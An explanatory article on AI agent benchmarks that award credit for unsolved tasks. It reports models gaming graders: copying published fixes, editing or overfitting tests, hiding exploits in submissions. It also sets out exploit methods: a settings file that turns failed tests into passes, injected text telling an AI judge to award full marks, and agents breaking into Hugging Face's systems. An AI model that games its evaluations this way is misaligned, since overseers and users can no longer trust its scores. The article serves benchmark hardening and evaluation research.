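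## Agent benchmarks that gave full marks for unsolved tasks

An agent benchmark tests the agent itself, unlike Parameter Golf, where coding agents wrote programs that OpenAI scored later. A model receives a task, works on it with tools such as a command line or a web browser, and leaves a result for a grader to check. An agent that can run commands during the test may be able to find the answer or change the grader instead of doing the task.

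### How a benchmark grades an agent

SWE-bench, one of the most widely used agent benchmarks, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a written description of the bug and the project's code from before the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the agent has fixed the bug. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the agent's changes, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

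SWE-bench runs its tests in the same container as the code that the agent has changed. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this lets an agent pass without repairing anything. Before grading, SWE-bench restores the test files on its list but leaves any new files in place. An agent can therefore add a settings file that the testing software loads automatically. Nine lines in that file are enough to make every failed test report a pass, so the grader counts the task as solved.

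An agent may also be able to find the published repair, either on the internet or in its copy of the project, since some copies included the project's later history.

### Near-perfect scores with nothing solved

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's exploit agent solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer.

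The paper by Wang and colleagues followed in May and covered ten benchmarks. Their tool, BenchJack, guides a coding agent through three stages. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and scores an entry, then searches for known kinds of flaw, and finally writes an exploit and keeps improving the exploit's score. The exploit had to start the benchmark in the official way and could do only what a model could do in a normal test.

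BenchJack found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. The examples below for the third, fourth and fifth classes are hypothetical.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | The agent replaces a program that the grader will run with one that prints the expected output |
| Answers come with the test | The agent can open a file of reference answers |
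| The grader runs the agent's code | A program sent in for testing contains commands that change the grader |
| The judge obeys the answer | A report tells the language model marking it to award full marks |
| Weak text matching | An answer lists twenty possible names, one of which matches the key |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks only that a server has stopped responding, so flooding it with data counts as finding its security flaw |
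| The grader trusts output the agent can change | The settings file in SWE-bench turns failures into passes |
| Excessive permissions | An agent with unrestricted internet access downloads the published repair |

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how far an exploit can raise the score. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Twenty faulty answer checks in a set of 500 tasks put 4% of the score at risk, while a flaw in one shared settings file can affect the whole score.

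The percentages also depend on the attacker's skill. An exploit scored 73% on OSWorld in April, but in May BenchJack scored at least 90% on every benchmark except AgentBench. A low figure may therefore mean only that nobody has written a better exploit yet.

None of this shows that any ranked system used these exploits. The Berkeley team could read the graders' code, whereas a model taking a test usually sees only the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how often models can cheat when they see only the task. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the instructions for 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to look for shortcuts. The models passed 323 of the tasks, or 16%, by cheating.

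On Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the five benchmarks, models told to cheat did so successfully on 13 of 89 tasks, or 15%. BenchJack's exploit passed nearly all of Terminal-Bench, and much of the difference probably comes from knowing how the grader works. The 15% doesn't measure how often models cheat when asked to solve the task. Finding that out requires reading the records of ordinary runs.

### Answers supplied by the entrant

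Stein, Brown and colleagues audited nine benchmarks in 2026 with Meerkat, a tool in which an AI agent searches large collections of run records. They found cheating by both models and developers. They alleged that the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2 passed answers to the model. An entry on that leaderboard combines a model with a harness, and the entrant may have built only the harness.

In April 2026, Terminal-Bench published its findings on three developers:

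- QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the folder of tests for each task as part of its set-up. QuantFlow said this was an accident, left over from the code it used for its own testing. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
- OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. Terminal-Bench removed the entry, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.
- ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing a file of notes. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and copied it into the notes. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those runs to zero.

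OpenBlock had already broken a rule on the first version of the benchmark by changing the time limits. It said it hadn't known this was cheating. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OB-1 took first place again after running with the correct limits, so its lead had not depended on the extra time. But a reader can't tell which tasks the agent would have solved without the encrypted solutions.

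The organisers now separate two kinds of misconduct, cheating and reward hacking. An entrant cheats by altering the benchmark to gain an advantage or by giving the agent information about particular tasks, and the organisers remove the entry at once. Reward hacking is when the model exploits a loophole, and the organisers score that run zero but keep the rest of the entry.

This division is sensible, because a company that hides answers in its software casts doubt on all its results, while a model that looks up one answer spoils only that result. The announcement lists ForgeCode's case under cheating but applies the penalty for reward hacking. That would be fair if the model looked for the solution without being told to, and lenient if the harness told it to. It is unclear from the announcement which happened.

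Removing Pilot without banning QuantFlow also seems right, since the score was misleading even if the upload was an accident.

Entrants must now supply a full record of every successful run, and an AI judge checks the records for reward hacking. This should catch a model that downloads a solution, since the command will appear in the record, but it may not catch a dishonest entrant. Zhong and colleagues point out that a developer who controls the harness can get around any defence in the grader's code. The organisers could run the entries themselves, as Kaggle does, but OB-1 would still have carried its encrypted answers, so they would also need tasks that no entrant had seen.

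### Cheating by the models

CAISI, the US agency whose definition of cheating appeared earlier, searched the records of its own past tests with an AI tool, and people confirmed each success the tool found. Hamin and Edelman give these rates, all of them minimums:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers | 0.3% |
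| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Brought about the required effect without using the intended security flaw | 4.8% |

Cybench uses puzzles from hacking contests, in which the solver has to find a secret string. Many contestants have published their solutions, and GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes found the string in them. In CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program. In one task, the agent was supposed to use the flaw to send a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this.

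The averages hide differences between models. CAISI ran five models on 498 of the SWE-bench tasks, for 2,490 runs in total. Five runs passed by overfitting the tests, and all five came from o4-mini, so its rate was 1% and the other models' rate was zero. On CVE-Bench, the rate also depended on which tasks were included, because several models found the same loopholes in a few tasks.

The models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench records guessed at the secret string in at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench, models edited the test files, which had no effect because the harness restores those files before grading. The low rates in the table are therefore partly due to existing defences, and a benchmark without them might have had far more false successes.

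Reward hacking is much more common on GSO, a benchmark in which agents make existing software run faster. An entry passes a task if its program still works correctly and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. Shetty and Jain (2025) classed 30% of attempts as reward hacks. Hacks that got past the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts on average and up to 30% for o3. Some models saved answers for reuse, as the winning entry in the eigenvalue contest had done, and others deleted features or wrote code that was fast only on the test inputs.

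GSO detects these hacks by giving GPT-5 the tests, the expert's changes, the model's changes and a rubric. GPT-5 judges each case several times, and the majority verdict is used. Shetty and Jain refined the rubric by checking hundreds of GPT-5's findings by hand. Their rates are not directly comparable with CAISI's, because theirs include failed hacks and because an illegitimate speed-up is harder to identify than a copied published answer.

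GSO gives credit only to programs that pass the correctness tests and reach the required speed-up, and most of the hacked programs were too slow. Between 1% and 5% still met both requirements. When the detector removed them, o3 dropped from second place to sixth. GSO now shows a "hack-adjusted" score next to the ordinary one.

More recent models may copy answers far more often. Cursor, a company that sells coding tools and trains its own model, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model retrieved the known repair in 63% of its successful runs, usually from the public web and less often from the project's later history.

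Cursor then removed the project history and blocked internet access except for approved software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

A model that copies an answer may still be able to solve the task without it. If Cursor had marked every copied repair as a failure, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32%, but it scored 73% when it couldn't copy. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself, assuming it again solved the tasks it had solved without copying the first time.

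Cursor has a commercial interest in how rival models look, but its own model lost the most. The result has two other limits. Cursor used copies of the tasks made before SWE-bench removed the later history from them, and models tried to hack the tasks more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

Blocking access also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Opus 4.6 was 2.8 points behind Composer 2.5 with access and 4.5 points ahead without it. A buyer going by the ordinary scores would have preferred Composer 2.5, which had relied more on looking things up.

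A developer can meet the same problem while training a model. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. The company grew suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly, and it traced the gain to reward hacking.

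Such behaviour can also affect systems outside the benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym.

### Three estimates from one set of runs

Organisers who find cheating in their records must still decide how to score it. METR (2026) showed how much this decision can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

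METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon. It rates each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

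| How METR counted cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A small example shows why the rule has such a large effect. A model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate is 40% and its horizon appears to be below 20 hours. If they are left out, the rate is 67% (four of six), and if they count as successes, it is 80%. In both of those cases, the horizon appears to be above 20 hours.

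METR also had few long tasks it could use to correct a bad estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that confidence interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR usually counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which assumes that the model would have failed without cheating. Cursor's results suggest that this is often wrong. Counting the runs as successes assumes that the model would have succeeded honestly. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, but a model may cheat mainly on tasks it finds hard.

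The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three for someone deciding whether to give the model real work, because it counts cheated tasks as failures. It is less suitable for judging whether a model is dangerous, since it may understate the model's ability. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied.

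OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was about confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

Rerunning the cheated tasks with the loopholes closed, as Cursor did, would give a better estimate than any rule for relabelling the old runs, but it costs more and the model may find another loophole. Readers need to know how cheated runs were counted before they compare two scores, just as they need to know which of the two harnesses produced an ARC-AGI-3 score.

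### Tests that rejected correct repairs

Agents can also lose marks for correct work. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to avoid this problem. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

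OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of software, and the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", so a model that made the change correctly but gave the function a different name failed.

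In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task description left out. One task's tests came from a repair that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that fault but failed because the other two remained.

There are about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only three points above the record. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the task did not clearly specify. The model's private reasoning included, from memory, the setting's name and the software version that introduced it.

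OpenAI therefore tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they had memorised. All three could reproduce published repairs or exact wording from some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one repair, including its line numbers, when given only the task's identifying code. As with Gemini's knowledge of ARC's colour codes, this doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score.

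OpenAI's audit also covered only problems that o3 often failed. This helps find tests that reject correct solutions, but it is likely to miss tests that accept incorrect ones, because a model would seldom fail those. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's main finding.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". The recommendation lasted about five months, until OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that around 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

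An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these and judged 200 to be broken, while five engineers per task identified 249. The problems included over-strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this last problem as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

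The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks had rejected every correct answer, no model could have scored above 73% without cheating. Models must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, through incomplete tests, lucky guesses, memory or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

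OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing. This would avoid published answers and tests written for another purpose, but it would cost much more than collecting tasks automatically from public projects.

Faulty tasks do not always change a ranking much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired them for version 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam had a similar result.

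### One agent attacks, another repairs

Benchmark designers have usually repaired loopholes one at a time, after somebody found them. Zhong and colleagues automated the search in June 2026. Their method uses three AI agents:

1. The hacker tries to pass a task without solving it. If it fails three times, the process stops.
2. The fixer reads the successful exploit and changes the grader to block it.
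3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If the new grader rejects its work, the change is undone and the fixer learns why.

The process then repeats with the repaired grader, because many tasks have several loopholes and blocking one leaves the others open. In one task, the agent has to set up a virtual screen that can show three resolutions. Models passed it by installing empty software packages, by starting a dummy process with the right name, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected text.

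Zhong and colleagues let the hacker read the grader's code, which models cannot see in an ordinary test. They hoped this would let a weak model find loopholes before a stronger one did. Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer, and fixers working on different tasks could share their repairs. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired graders without seeing their code.

| Test with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original grader | Repaired grader |
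|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks using known exploits that succeeded | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks without hints that succeeded | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest attempts that passed | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks using known exploits that succeeded | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks without hints that succeeded | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench: honest attempts that passed | 76% | 65% |

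On KernelBench, the repairs also stopped Claude Opus 4.7, which had succeeded in 61% of its attacks without hints. All KernelBench tasks use the same grader, so a repair for one protects the rest. The final grader for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal-Bench tasks have more varied graders, which probably explains much of why the improvement there was smaller.

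The KernelBench grader accepted 98% of honest attempts only after a repair. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution did not use the standard method of loading a custom kernel, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked the method along with the exploits. The final grader rejected every honest attempt. Zhong and colleagues then had a model relax the excessive restrictions, which restored the pass rate to 98% without letting the attacks back in. The pass rate for honest attempts is as important as the rate for attacks, because a grader that rejects everything also blocks every attack.

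On Terminal-Bench, where they did use a solver, the pass rate for honest attempts still fell by 11 points. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to graders that had become too strict. In one task, a new check rejected programs that used a legitimate variation of a statistical method. Some of the other rejected attempts may have contained real mistakes that the old grader had missed, in which case wrongful rejections account for less than the full 11 points.

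BenchJack can work in a similar loop of attack and repair. One round of repairs blocked almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the benchmarks had become much safer. After up to three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in those four were still open to attack, and BenchJack found no exploits in OSWorld or WebArena, a test of web browsing, though it may have missed some. The other benchmarks had deeper faults, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, and would need a new design.

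Some tasks can't be graded properly in their present form. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no change to the grader's code would let it distinguish the two.

Reading the records after a test is still useful for catching what the repairs miss. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several detectors on programming problems that were easy to hack. An AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding secret tests helped very little. Secret tests can expose a program that works only on known inputs, but not a correct fix that the agent copied. Wang and colleagues are more sceptical of AI judges and cite research in which such detectors were easy to fool. The two views are compatible because the good results concern unambiguous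 hacks, and it is harder to detect a hack that the model conceals.

Terminal-Bench has since become a continuously maintained benchmark. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, two of them because their solutions had become public, and repaired 19 others. Each new version makes older scores harder to compare with newer ones, so a score now means little without its version number.
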